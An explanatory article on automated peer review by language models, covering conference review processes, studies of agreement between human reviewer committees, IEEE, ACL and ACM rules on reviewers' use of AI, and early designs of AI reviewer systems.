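# Automated peer review by language models: reviewer guidelines, agreement with human reviewers, and the risks to scientific quality control

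## Peer review and the arrival of language models

In peer review, independent experts check a scientific paper before a journal or conference publishes it. These reviewers look for errors, judge how much the work adds to its field and advise on whether to publish it. They are almost never paid, and Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. Language models can now write reviews too, and some journals, conferences and individual reviewers have begun using them to do so.

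A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to answer or continue the text it receives. A prompt is the text a person gives it. Verma's team built prompts from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) reviewer instructions, then had six OpenAI models review 137 papers. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, ran their models as agents that could open a paper's manuscript, supplementary files, figures and source code. An AI review is a review whose content a language model wrote, and an AI reviewer is the model together with its instructions and tools.

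### From submission to decision

Computer science conferences review full papers, and Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that researchers often rank these conferences equal to or above journals. Most research on AI reviewers concerns such conferences because AI researchers have mostly tested the systems on papers from their own field.

The program chairs of the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, describe its review process in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Authors uploaded their papers, without their names, by 28 May. An area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, suggested reviewers for each paper. Conferences also use software to match reviewers to topics and let reviewers bid for papers they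 would like to read. By 3 August nearly every submission had at least three reviews.

Each reviewer filled in a form with a summary, a main review covering originality, quality, clarity and significance, a rating from 1 to 10, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant "trivial or wrong", 6 meant just above the acceptance threshold, and 10 meant the top 5% of accepted papers. The authors had a week to reply. Reviewers then discussed the paper and could change their ratings. Next, the area chair recommended accepting or rejecting the paper and explained why in a meta-review. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across area chairs and helped the program chairs decide borderline cases. Authors learned the result on 28 September, four months after submitting. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 papers, or 25.6%.

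Organisers can reject a paper without regard to its reviews, which is called a desk rejection. At ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing service of the ACL, the grounds include exceeding the page limit and omitting the limitations section. At the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, organisers desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions and authors withdrew 5,042 (ICLR, 2026).

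Reviewers' ratings are only advice to the area chair. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS program chairs wrote that they often sided with area chairs who fought for a paper its reviewers disliked. They also rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair documented a serious problem that the reviewers had missed. And they noticed reviewers raising a score merely to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private, so published scores may not reflect what reviewers thought.

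Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accept papers on a rolling schedule, outside the conference cycle (NeurIPS, 2026). An editor does the area chair's job, and can ask for a revision and send the new version back to the same reviewers, sometimes more than once. This takes time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite a 2016 article that gives a median of 100 to 160 days from submission to publication at major science journals.

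### The two jobs of a review

A review gives authors criticism they can use to improve the paper and gives an editor or area chair grounds for a decision. The criticism matters even when the paper is rejected, because many authors later publish the work elsewhere. The chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference found that more than a third of the papers they had rejected went on to appear in other high-quality venues.

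Giving authors feedback and deciding which papers to accept require different skills. Useful feedback has to be specific and mostly correct, but an author can ignore a bad suggestion with little harm, and a review that misses half the problems can still help with the other half. Deciding requires judging which flaws are fatal and which are cosmetic, and holding thousands of papers to one standard. A model could do well at feedback and badly at decisions, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

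### The growth in submissions

The main pressure towards automation is volume. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received about 15,000 submissions for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026, though the 2026 figure counts registered abstracts. Verma puts the number of papers at nearly 29,000, and 22,977 went on to full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference's committee had to grow to over 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the year before.

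Other conferences have grown in much the same way:

| Conference | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | 6,538 in 2023 | 24,661 in 2026 |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | 3,182 in 2023 | 6,730 in 2026 |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 in 2020 | 21,575 in 2025 |

The newest figure shows the steepest increase but is also the least official. ICLR 2027 received 55,972 submissions, almost three times the 2026 total, according to a table by Denny Zhou that Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media.

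Conferences try to recruit reviewers in step with papers by requiring authors to review in return, as "reciprocal reviewers." This works only if the authors can review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, according to ICLR's submission policies for 2027, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of the rest. ICLR now limits how many papers each author may submit and will desk-reject the excess at random. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs said they had to take on more first-time area chairs and that popular new topics were growing faster than the number of people who knew them. These shortages make language models appealing as reviewers. AAAI's AI reviewer covered all 22,977 papers in under a day, at less than a dollar each.

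### How well human reviewers agree

Researchers usually judge an AI reviewer by its reviewer alignment, meaning how closely its scores, recommendations and criticisms match those of human reviewers of the same paper. Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" refers to getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. A reviewer alignment figure is hard to interpret without knowing how closely human reviewers match each other, which NeurIPS has measured twice.

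In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. They picked a tenth of the papers at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split the chairs and reviewers at random into two committees. Neither committee knew about the other, but authors who had submitted the papers knew about both and answered the two sets of reviews separately.

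| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

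The committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers in each experiment, but rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The overall disagreement rate was lower because most papers would be rejected by any committee. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted in 2021, both accepted only 99. Agreement was still better than chance, since under random selection the other committee would have rejected about 77% of the papers that one committee accepted.

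Some of the disagreement is harmless. Area chairs and senior area chairs later gave feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and in 48% of the answers they said the paper was borderline and there was no real dispute. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work that the other had overlooked.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, traced much of the 2014 result to differences of opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ as

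$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the quality on which all reviewers would agree, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ tends to be, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the variances came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With generosity removed, the shared part makes up 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or almost exactly half. The other half is opinion that the paper's other reviewers do not share.

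Cortes and Lawrence also compared the papers' scores with their citations seven years later. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but they did correlate among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. They acknowledge that citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth.

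More recent data point the same way. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees for each paper, and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The simulated committees were somewhat more consistent than the real ones in the 2021 experiment, so the true rate may be a little higher. Growth has clearly made reviewing more laborious, but the evidence that it has made decisions more random is much weaker.

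This limits what anyone can learn by asking whether a model "matches humans". An AI reviewer that reproduced one 2021 committee's decisions on 77% of papers would agree with it as often as the other human committee did. A program that rejected every paper would also reach 77%, since the committees accepted only 22.7% of the papers on average. Raw agreement on decisions therefore cannot distinguish a good reviewer from a program that rejects everything.

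Scores give a better measure, but agreement with them is limited too. If the two committees' errors were independent and about equal in size, even a perfect judge of the quality they both perceive would correlate with one committee's average score at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. A model could therefore score somewhat above the human figure of 0.59, but a result near 1 would suggest a problem, perhaps that the model had already seen the outcome.

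Statistical corrections also cannot remove the problem Cortes and Lawrence raised when they warned that "consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that ranked papers by reference list length would agree perfectly and choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence added that some variation may be good when errors are inevitable, because it stops the same kind of paper from losing every time. They were writing about human committees, but I think the point has more force when one model reviews every paper.

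Two reviewers can also recommend the same decision for entirely different reasons and give authors very different advice. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, which covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that the first had raised. A fair test of an AI reviewer needs to compare its agreement with human reviewers to the agreement between human reviewers on the same papers, or use a standard of truth that does not depend on reviewers' opinions.

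### Where a model can take part

Language models are least involved in peer review when they comment on papers before review begins. In September 2026 ICLR offered authors private comments from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the company's Gemini models. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, promised that reviewers and area chairs would not see the comments. The tool does only the first job of a review. When ICML ran it earlier in the year, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This figure is self-reported and excludes authors who did not respond.

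A model can also assist the reviewer. Under the more permissive of two policies at ICML 2026, reviewers could use one to understand a paper and its related work and to polish their own prose. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. In the survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran afterwards, reviewers most often reported using models to polish their prose (73.8%) and understand the paper (66.5%). The distinction between understanding a paper and judging it is blurry in practice, because a model's account of a paper shapes the judgment of a reviewer who relies on it.

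A model can also comment on a human reviewer's draft, and the reviewer then decides what to change. ICLR tried this in 2025.

A venue can also add a labeled AI review to the human ones. AAAI did so for its 2026 conference and kept scores and recommendations out of the AI reviews. TMLR announced in July 2026 that every submission would get an AI review that assesses only whether the paper is sound. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, scheduled an AI review for release to authors on the same day as the human reviews. Under this arrangement the human workload stays the same or grows, because somebody has to read the extra review.

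Language models would save much labour only if they replaced human reviewers, so that a model's score counted towards the decision and the venue needed fewer people. AAAI replaced no human reviewers, and TMLR kept its usual human reviews. Some reviewers have made the substitution themselves by submitting a model's review as their own.

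## What IEEE and ACL ask of reviewers

Whether a reviewer breaks a rule by submitting a review written by a language model depends on the venue, and sometimes on which of the venue's documents the reviewer has read. IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is a professional society that publishes journals, magazines and conference proceedings in engineering and computing. ACL is the society for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. Both wrote their guidelines for human reviewers and added rules about AI later. The older parts still matter because they describe what a competent review contains, and because researchers paste such guidelines into a model's prompt, as Verma's team did with ACL's.

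IEEE spreads its rules over several documents. The governing text is the operations manual of its Publication Services and Products Board. The contents list of the edition amended on 1 March 2024 includes no AI principles (IEEE, 2024). IEEE's website now refers readers to AI principles on pages 5 and 6 of the manual, so a newer edition must exist. IEEE's *PSPB Operations Manual* (2026), the notice of a talk for journal editors on 24 April 2026, mentions further updates. The IEEE Author Center, a website for authors and reviewers, restates the rules in plainer language on undated pages, and IEEE societies and journals add their own instructions.

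ACL's instructions are easier to date because ACL Rolling Review keeps its reviewer guidelines on one page with a changelog. The first version is dated 2 November 2021, a major rewrite followed on 21 October 2024, and the last entry is from 1 May 2025. ACL Rolling Review has announced later changes separately, most recently in *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), from 11 September. The AI rules are in a different document, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, by Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024). ACL's executive committee first approved it in June 2024 and most recently approved a revision on 26 September 2025.

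### IEEE: a short report and a recommendation

IEEE screens each article and then sends it to at least two independent reviewers. Each reviewer writes a four-part report. The summary briefly restates the article's purpose and findings. Major concerns are problems with the methods, data or analysis, and minor concerns are problems with clarity, structure or presentation. The overall feedback covers strengths and weaknesses and ends with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. IEEE asks for criticism that authors can act on, with reasons and examples. A reviewer who finds an article too badly written to evaluate should tell the editor.

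A reviewer's recommendation is advice to an editor. Under IEEE's *Submission and Peer Review Policies*, the editor-in-chief is accountable for every acceptance and rejection, and authors should receive a written explanation, especially when their paper is rejected.

The meanings of accept, revise and reject vary among IEEE journals. The IEEE Power & Energy Society's *Transactions Reviewer and Associate Editor Guidelines* (2024) warn reviewers that a correct paper may still not merit publication, because it "might just be a new twist on an old idea." The society's journals have room for about a third of what they receive. Reviewers ask whether the method is new, good, interesting and of long-term value, and a paper that fails on any of these will probably be rejected. They may ask for a revision only when the paper is unclear or has small defects such as unreadable figures. A missing experiment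 is grounds for rejection, whereas many other journals would ask the authors to run it. A model asked to choose among the three labels without being given these rules will apply some other journal's standard.

IEEE also forbids reviewers from suggesting irrelevant or excessive references and requires them to explain why each suggestion belongs. These rules are meant to stop reviewers from using their position to collect citations. *Reviewer Best Practices*, from IEEE's large open-access journal IEEE Access, encourages reviewers to name a neglected topic instead of particular articles, and to justify any article they do name. ARR, by contrast, asks reviewers for the titles of missing references, because authors cannot answer a comment as vague as "The paper is missing relevant references." A language model has no citations to gain, but it can invent references, so a venue that gave it ARR's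 instruction would need someone to check that the suggested papers exist.

Reviewers must keep the article confidential and may not use its unpublished content for personal gain. IEEE Access also says reviewers should not run a submission through a plagiarism checker or an AI detector, because the journal does its own screening and the upload would expose the manuscript. IEEE still asks reviewers to watch for misconduct, including plagiarism, invented data, altered images and the same article sent to several venues at once, and to report suspicions to the editor, who keeps the reviewer anonymous.

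### ACL: a procedure against bad habits

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has far longer guidelines, much of which cover errors that reviewers commonly make. Its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) set a standard of three reviews and one meta-review for every paper, all within a two-month cycle. Reviewers begin by skimming their assigned papers to check whether they are qualified to review them. ARR assigns papers semi-automatically and admits that the match is sometimes poor, so it asks reviewers to say which parts they did not check, such as a proof. It also asks them to request a different paper if they know the authors well enough to be biased, and to step aside if the work closely resembles something they are about to submit.

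ARR then tells reviewers to read the paper at least twice. On the first pass they ask what the research question is, what the authors did to answer it and whether the answer would advance the field, without looking at the results. ARR gives this advice because results look obvious once known, and because people discount findings that contradict their beliefs. On the second pass reviewers examine the evidence, checking soundness, proofs, argument and novelty. They may search for related work only after drafting the review, because many papers are also online as preprints that name the authors. ACL gives the same advice to all its venues, and asks reviewers who discover the authors' names to tell the area chair but not their fellow reviewers.

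These steps are hard to carry over to a model. Telling a model to postpone the search does little if the preprint was in its training data. A developer could hide the results on a first pass and reveal them on a second, but would have to build this into the system, because pasting the guidelines into a prompt does not do it.

Criticism has to be specific enough for an area chair to follow without opening the paper. Instead of writing "X is not clear," a reviewer should name what is missing from the description of X. A reviewer who says the work is not novel should cite the earlier work. ACL tells reviewers not to expect an experimental comparison with work that appeared less than three months before the submission deadline.

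Before submitting, reviewers check their draft against a list of bad reasons for criticism, which ARR labels H1 to H16. (By May 2026 ARR was counting 17.) Any of them can point to a real problem, but a reviewer who relies on one has to argue for it. Five examples give the flavour:

- **H1, the results are not surprising.** Many findings look obvious in hindsight, and nobody may have tested an intuitive one before.
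- **H5, the results do not beat the state of the art.** A paper can improve efficiency, fairness or interpretability instead. Failing to beat the best system counts against authors only if they claimed to have done so.
- **H10, the method was tested only on a language other than English.** Research that tests only on English has the same limit, and reviewers seldom object to that.
- **H13, the authors could also run another experiment.** This is true of every paper. The request belongs under suggestions unless the paper's own claim depends on the experiment.
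- **H16, the paper has limitations.** ACL venues generally require a limitations section, so copying it into the list of weaknesses punishes authors for honesty.

One comparison suggests that language models lean towards the habit ARR warns against in H13, asking for unnecessary experiments. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL review 81 papers from ICLR 2026 and *Nature Communications*. Requests for new experiments made up 30–31% of the models' recommendations and 21% of the human reviewers'. Humans asked for clarification more often. Some of the models' requests were surely justified, but the comparison does not separate these from the unnecessary ones.

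A second list covers faults in papers. Its codes stand for methodology (M), the terms for obtaining or releasing data and other materials (T), experimental results (R) and general issues (G). M1 applies when authors use a language model to grade results without showing that its grades are reliable. R1 covers misleading statistics, including reporting the best of an unknown number of trials. R2 covers conclusions broader than the sample supports, such as a claim about language models in general based on tests of models of one size. T2 covers unclear licences. G5 covers citations to papers that do not support the claim. ARR finds these increasingly often as authors rely on machine-written summaries of papers they have not read.

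### Scores, replies and second rounds

Since February 2025, ARR reviewers have given separate scores for soundness, excitement and overall assessment. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports the claims, and the text of the review has to justify the score. If a reviewer gives a low soundness score but names no major fault, ARR takes this as a sign that the review omits the reviewer's real reasons. Excitement reflects personal taste and needs no justification. The overall assessment combines the two with other considerations such as novelty and likely impact, so a reviewer can recommend a useful dataset that they did not find exciting.

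Scoring soundness and excitement separately helps with the subjective opinion that Cortes and Lawrence found in NeurIPS scores. Reviewers' tastes still differ, but an area chair can see when two reviewers agree about the evidence and disagree about the paper's appeal. Soundness is also a fairer basis for comparing an AI reviewer with people, because we would expect a good model to agree with humans on it, while the model's excitement score is hard to interpret.

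ARR asks reviewers at least to acknowledge the authors' reply, and to add a note to the review if it changed their mind. It also warns that a reviewer may take a weakness more seriously after seeing a colleague mention it, or drop an opinion because someone more famous disagrees. ARR suggests that strong disagreement among reviewers may mean the paper is doing something unusual and interesting.

Reviewers of a resubmitted paper who saw the earlier version should judge whether the authors fixed the old problems, and should not raise new ones unless the revision created them. Otherwise a paper could draw new objections in every cycle and never leave review. New reviewers write their own draft before reading the earlier reviews. Those standing in for an unavailable earlier reviewer must move any new complaint to the suggestions unless it is critical to soundness. An AI reviewer that started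 afresh each time would break this rule by default, since a model asked for weaknesses can nearly always produce some. This is easy to fix by giving the model the earlier reviews and the authors' revision notes.

### What IEEE forbids

IEEE has published at least three versions of its AI rule for reviewers, and they differ on what a reviewer may do with a private model.

The most widely repeated version of the rule in IEEE's submission policies forbids reviewers to process a manuscript, or information about it, through a public platform "directly or indirectly" to generate review content with AI. IEEE calls this a breach of confidentiality "because AI systems generally learn from any input." IEEE (2025) published this version in its September newsletter for authors, and IEEE PES (2025) repeated it on 8 December.

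The Author Center is stricter: "Do not use AI tools (e.g., ChatGPT, Gemini) to generate or draft reviews." It cites confidentiality and reviewers' responsibility for their own assessments, since IEEE chose them for what they know and "not for outsourced judgment." An earlier copy of the page quoted section 8.2.2.A.4 of the manual and had only the public-platform rule, so IEEE has since tightened the page's guidance.

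In the third and strictest version, an undated news item on the website of its Photonics Society, IEEE tells reviewers not to use AI systems, "public or private, when conducting peer reviews."

IEEE's reason for the public-platform rule does not apply to every tool. Some consumer chatbots do learn from what people type into them, but a model running on the reviewer's own computer does not send the manuscript anywhere, and some companies sell access under contracts that rule out training on customers' data. A reviewer could have either kind of tool write the whole review without breaching confidentiality. It is also unclear whether a paid account under such a contract counts as a "public platform." And because the rule concerns AI that generates content for a review, a reviewer might think it allows asking a public chatbot to explain a difficult passage, although that would also give the chatbot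 the manuscript.

The Author Center's instruction closes the first gap by banning drafting with any tool. It leaves other uses open, such as asking a private model to check a derivation or to criticise a review the person has already written. Its appeal to judgement also combines two claims, one of which could be false while the other holds. The first, which IEEE Access makes to its reviewers, is that an AI tool cannot replicate their expertise. This is an empirical claim and may already be false for some parts of the job. The second is about responsibility. IEEE wants a person whom the editor chose to answer for the evaluation, and a better model would not weaken that claim.

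The rules are least clear on editing. The section on authors in IEEE's submission policies exempts grammar and editing tools from disclosure. A shorter IEEE summary combines the rules for authors and reviewers and calls editing "outside the scope of the above policies." A reviewer could take this as permission to paste a draft review into a public chatbot, even though a draft review is clearly information about a manuscript.

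### What ACL forbids

ACL has separate rules for confidentiality and authorship, which makes them easier to apply. On authorship, Cahill and colleagues require reviewers to read the whole paper and to write "the content and argument of the review by themselves." Reviewers may not use generative tools for the first draft. The same applies to area chairs when they write the argument of a meta-review. Reviewers may use tools to paraphrase their text, which helps non-native English speakers, and to help check proofs.

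To protect confidentiality, nobody may upload any part of a manuscript to a tool that does not preserve privacy. The same rule covers reviews, because a review can reveal the paper's content. An ACL reviewer may therefore use a model to polish a review only if the tool preserves privacy. ARR adds that it values reviews for their content and prefers a reviewer's own voice, even in imperfect English.

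ACL's example of a privacy-preserving tool is one that "doesn't store input data," and its example of a tool that isn't privacy-preserving is one that stores data for a commercial purpose. Many services fit neither example, such as those that keep text for some weeks to look for abuse and then delete it. Reviewers have to guess whether these services count as privacy-preserving.

ACL lets reviewers use tools to check proofs, so the most important point in a review can come from a machine. This happens when a tool finds that a step in a proof fails and the reviewer confirms and reports it. ACL treats this as assistance, but would presumably treat a model's remark that an experiment lacks a control group as content. The remark about experimental design may be closer to a judgement, but a reviewer can verify a missing control group as well as a gap in a proof. This distinction was easier to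 maintain in 2024, when models were poor at finding real errors in proofs. By 2026 ICML authors were reporting significant gaps that Google's tool had found in their theoretical results.

These rules apply to individual reviewers, so the organisations can still run AI reviewers themselves. *AI Reviewer (AIR) Trial for Responsible, Secure, and Efficient Peer Review* (Wang, Çukur and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, supported by IEEE, in which models write full reviews with recommendations. The journal processes manuscripts on a dedicated computer inside IEEE's firewall, and editors still make the decisions. EMNLP 2026, one of ACL's main conferences, gave authors AI-generated feedback, and *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) compares the usefulness and accuracy of AI-written reports.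 These uses are consistent with the rules because a venue that runs the model itself controls where the manuscript goes and knows which reviews are machine-written. When a reviewer secretly uses a model, the editor doesn't know where the manuscript went or that a machine wrote the review.

### What ACM allows

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) bases its rules for using AI in peer review almost entirely on confidentiality. Reviewers may not upload a submission to any system that does not promise to keep it confidential. If a system does promise this, as enterprise versions of chatbots often do, reviewers may use it to improve or even draft a review. They remain responsible for everything in the review, including bias and offensive language, and must find out whether the tool stores or trains on what they enter. They may also polish a review with an ordinary chatbot after removing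 anything that could identify the paper, its authors or the reviewer.

ACM and IEEE both hold the reviewer responsible, but they reach opposite conclusions about drafting. ACM lets a person take responsibility for text by checking and signing it, while ACL and the IEEE Author Center require the reviewer to do the thinking first. The argument for thinking first is that a reader who starts from a fluent draft tends to accept its framing and stop looking for what it missed. The argument for ACM's position is that nobody can observe whether a reviewer thought first, so a rule requiring it mostly restrains conscientious reviewers.

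The table applies the five wordings to the same acts. "Yes" means that the rule either permits the act or does not reach it.

| What the reviewer does | IEEE, "public platform" | IEEE Author Center | IEEE, "public or private" | ACL | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a public chatbot write the review | No | No | No | No | No |
| Has a model on their own computer write the first draft | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
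| Polishes their own draft with a public chatbot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | After removing identifying details |
| Polishes their own draft with a model on their own computer | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Checks a proof with a model on their own computer | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Probably |

An IEEE reviewer who wants to be safe has to follow the strictest wording.

### Penalties at ARR

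ACL Rolling Review (ARR) backs its rules with a penalty that matters to reviewers. Its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) introduced the category of "highly irresponsible" reviewers, which covers those who miss the deadline without warning, write extremely terse reviews of good-faith papers, or egregiously violate the rules on tone or language models. Program chairs decide who falls into this category, on their own judgement or after complaints from authors.

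ARR separates reviewing from acceptance. Authors get their reviews and then "commit" the paper to a conference, which decides whether to accept it. A highly irresponsible reviewer can neither commit a paper nor submit or resubmit one during the next cycle. The ban covers every paper the person has co-authored, so colleagues who reviewed diligently lose a cycle too. ARR intends this to make research teams police themselves. It borrowed the idea from CVPR, a computer vision conference. In 2025, CVPR's chairs rejected 19 papers because an author had reviewed irresponsibly, though they would otherwise have accepted them.

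ARR has since added further sanctions. From January 2026 it desk-rejects papers whose authors fail to register as reviewers or to complete their reviewing checklists on time. When someone's reviews are late, it withholds the reviews of that person's own papers. Under the September 2026 policy, each submission must either name a qualified person who will review or chair in return, or enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. The named person vouches that the paper is ready for a top conference and can support at most two papers. If they drop out without finding a replacement, ARR desk-rejects the papers they were supporting and any they co-authored.

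The reason is that submissions grew faster than the number of qualified reviewers. Between January and May 2026, submissions to ARR rose 62%, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of qualified reviewers rose 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from about 3.7 reviews to 4.8. ARR imposed the extra work at short notice and conceded that it might lower the quality of reviews.

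A reviewer with two unexpected papers and a deadline risks a ban for submitting late, writing too little, or having a model write the review. Chairs will always notice a late review and can easily spot a terse one, but they have to infer the use of a model from the text. So the penalty probably does more to make reviewers submit something on time than to make them write it themselves. ARR also asks reviewers to disclose AI tools on the review form, where authors can see the answer, but this depends on reviewers being honest.

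### Rules at 111 venues

Fichtl and colleagues collected the reviewer policies of 111 venues between 1 and 27 May 2026. They took 63 highly ranked conferences in AI and neighbouring fields, and 48 medical journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of citations per article) in six specialties. They put each venue into one of four classes:

| Policy on AI in reviewing | AI and NLP conferences (63) | Medical journals (48) |
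|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| The venue runs its own AI reviewer | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 |

The conferences that partly permit AI mostly allow help with language, while 15 of the 18 medical journals that allow some use forbid uploading the manuscript. Fichtl and colleagues attribute the stricter medical rules to a more developed tradition of publication ethics, particularly the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which most of these journals follow. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans ultimately responsible for anything AI helps to produce, and ACM uses the same principle to justify permitting AI use.

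The survey's counts reflect the general mood well, but they are a poor guide to what a particular reviewer may do. The survey records that ACL allows polishing but omits its ban on uploads to tools that store data, so a reader would think ACL is less strict than NeurIPS, which has both labels. It counts *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* as a venue that runs its own AI reviewer, although the journal's human reviewers remain under IEEE's restrictions. It counts three IEEE conferences, ICRA, ICDE and ICDM, as prohibiting AI, which suggests that the survey's coders read IEEE's rules strictly. It counts ICML as partly allowing AI, although ICML ran a total ban alongside its permissive policy in 2026.

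### Which duties a machine could check

ARR has started to check some reviewer duties by machine, without letting the machine write reviews. Reviewers can paste the weaknesses section of a draft into REVAS, a tool built by researchers at TU Darmstadt and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* explains that the tool comments on whether a review meets general standards, and reviewers decide what to do about the comments. In March 2026 it assessed whether reviewers' criticisms were specific, verifiable, helpful and possible to act on. In May it gained checks for 10 of the 17 bad reasons for criticism, including H1, H5, H13 and H16.

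REVAS receives only the review text and runs on MBZUAI's own computers, to comply with ACL's confidentiality rule. In the March trial, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews improved by its own measure after reviewers edited them. This shows only that reviewers can meet the tool's criteria. ACL Rolling Review plans to check whether paper authors complain less about reviews, which is a better test.

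Automated systems can also check papers. Before publishing the ACL 2026 proceedings, ACL used one to look for references that did not exist, a task that would have taken people weeks. Experts confirmed each reference it flagged, and ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

The same division suits many reviewer duties. A machine can check duties whose breach shows up in a document or a database, but a person must be responsible for those that consist of a promise, or of a judgement that someone else will act on and may want to challenge. The table sorts the duties in IEEE's and ACL's guidelines on that basis. The sorting is a judgement, and stronger models could move more work into the middle column, though some would remain in the last.

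| Duty | What a machine could check | What needs a responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| Be qualified to review the paper | Whether the reviewer has published on the topic | Admitting which parts they could not judge |
| Declare conflicts of interest | Shared employers and past co-authors | Disclosing friendships, rivalries and guesses about who wrote the paper |
| Keep the paper confidential | Little, beyond controlling who can download it | The promise itself |
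| Flag papers that break the venue's rules | Page limits, missing sections, references that do not exist | Confirming the breach before a rejection |
| Find errors in proofs, statistics and methods | Many individual errors, with false alarms | Deciding whether an error undermines the paper's claim |
| Judge novelty | Similar earlier work | Deciding whether the difference matters |
| Write specific and professional criticism | Vagueness, rudeness and most of the listed bad reasons | Standing by the criticism when the authors challenge it |
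| Suggest references fairly | Whether they exist, and whether the reviewer wrote them | Explaining why the paper needs them |
| Match the scores to the text | A low soundness score with no major fault in the review | Choosing the scores |
| Say how exciting the work is | Nothing | All of it, since the score reports a person's taste |
| Answer the authors | Whether the reviewer replied | Changing their mind, or explaining why not |
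| Recommend accepting, revising or rejecting | Whether the recommendation fits the listed concerns | The recommendation |

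## How automated reviewers are built

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model given a single prompt containing a venue's guidelines and the text of a paper. More elaborate designs split the review into stages, let the model open files and run programs, or merge reports from several models. Some developers also train the model on human reviews. Many systems combine these methods.

### One prompt

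In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) tested a nearly minimal prompt on 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025. It gave the model the role of a reviewer, guidelines adapted from ICLR's and a blank review form, followed by "Review the following paper:" and the full text. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models gave average ratings between 6.9 and 8.1 out of 10, whereas the human reviewers averaged 5.4. A conference that followed the model with the highest ratings would have accepted most of the papers.

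A simple improvement is to ask the model to reason step by step before it writes the review. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and the reviews became significantly more like human ones. It also tested giving the models retrieved literature. The effect varied by model, and some reviews got worse, possibly because a model given related papers can easily criticize a submission for not comparing its work with them.

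### A fixed sequence of stages

Some automated reviewers use a single prompt to check everything at once, while others ask the model narrower questions in turn. Reviewer2, a 2024 system covered in the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), uses one model to list the aspects of a paper that deserve attention and a second to write a review that addresses them. The system that Biswas and colleagues built for AAAI-26 reviewed every paper on the same five aspects.

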